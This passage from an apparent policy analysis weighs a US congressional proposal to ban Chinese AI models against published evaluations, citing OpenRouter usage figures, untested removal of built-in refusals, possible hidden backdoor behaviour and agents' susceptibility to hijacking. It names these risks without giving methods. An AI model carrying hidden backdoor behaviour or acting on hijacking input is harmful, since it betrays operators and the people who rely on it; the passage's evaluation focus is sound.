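Cyberattack is the only close match. Some of the other gaps are reasonable, because an evaluator cannot measure copying or dependence by asking a model questions. Investigators find copying in the account records of American companies, and dependence in sales and usage data. Uren cites figures from the House report showing that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026. Those figures do not count use by companies that run the models on their own machines.

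CAISI states that it did not test any model whose built-in refusals had been removed. It could have tested the removal of safeguards, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, and the committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk on the list to assess. The committees warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, a warning Uren calls "a bit handwavy". He points out that the same could be true of any AI system and that companies should always plan for it. Sixteen months earlier, the Action Plan had asked CAISI to consider backdoors. A published search for them, even one that found nothing, would have given the committees firmer evidence to cite.

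The committees nevertheless want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A Department of Homeland Security order had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies. Published tests support part of the committees' proposal, since an agent that is easy to hijack should not be used in a power station's control room. But GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and a ban by country would treat it the same as R1. The committees' case for a general ban is based more on distrust of Beijing and concern about dependence than on anything evaluators have measured.
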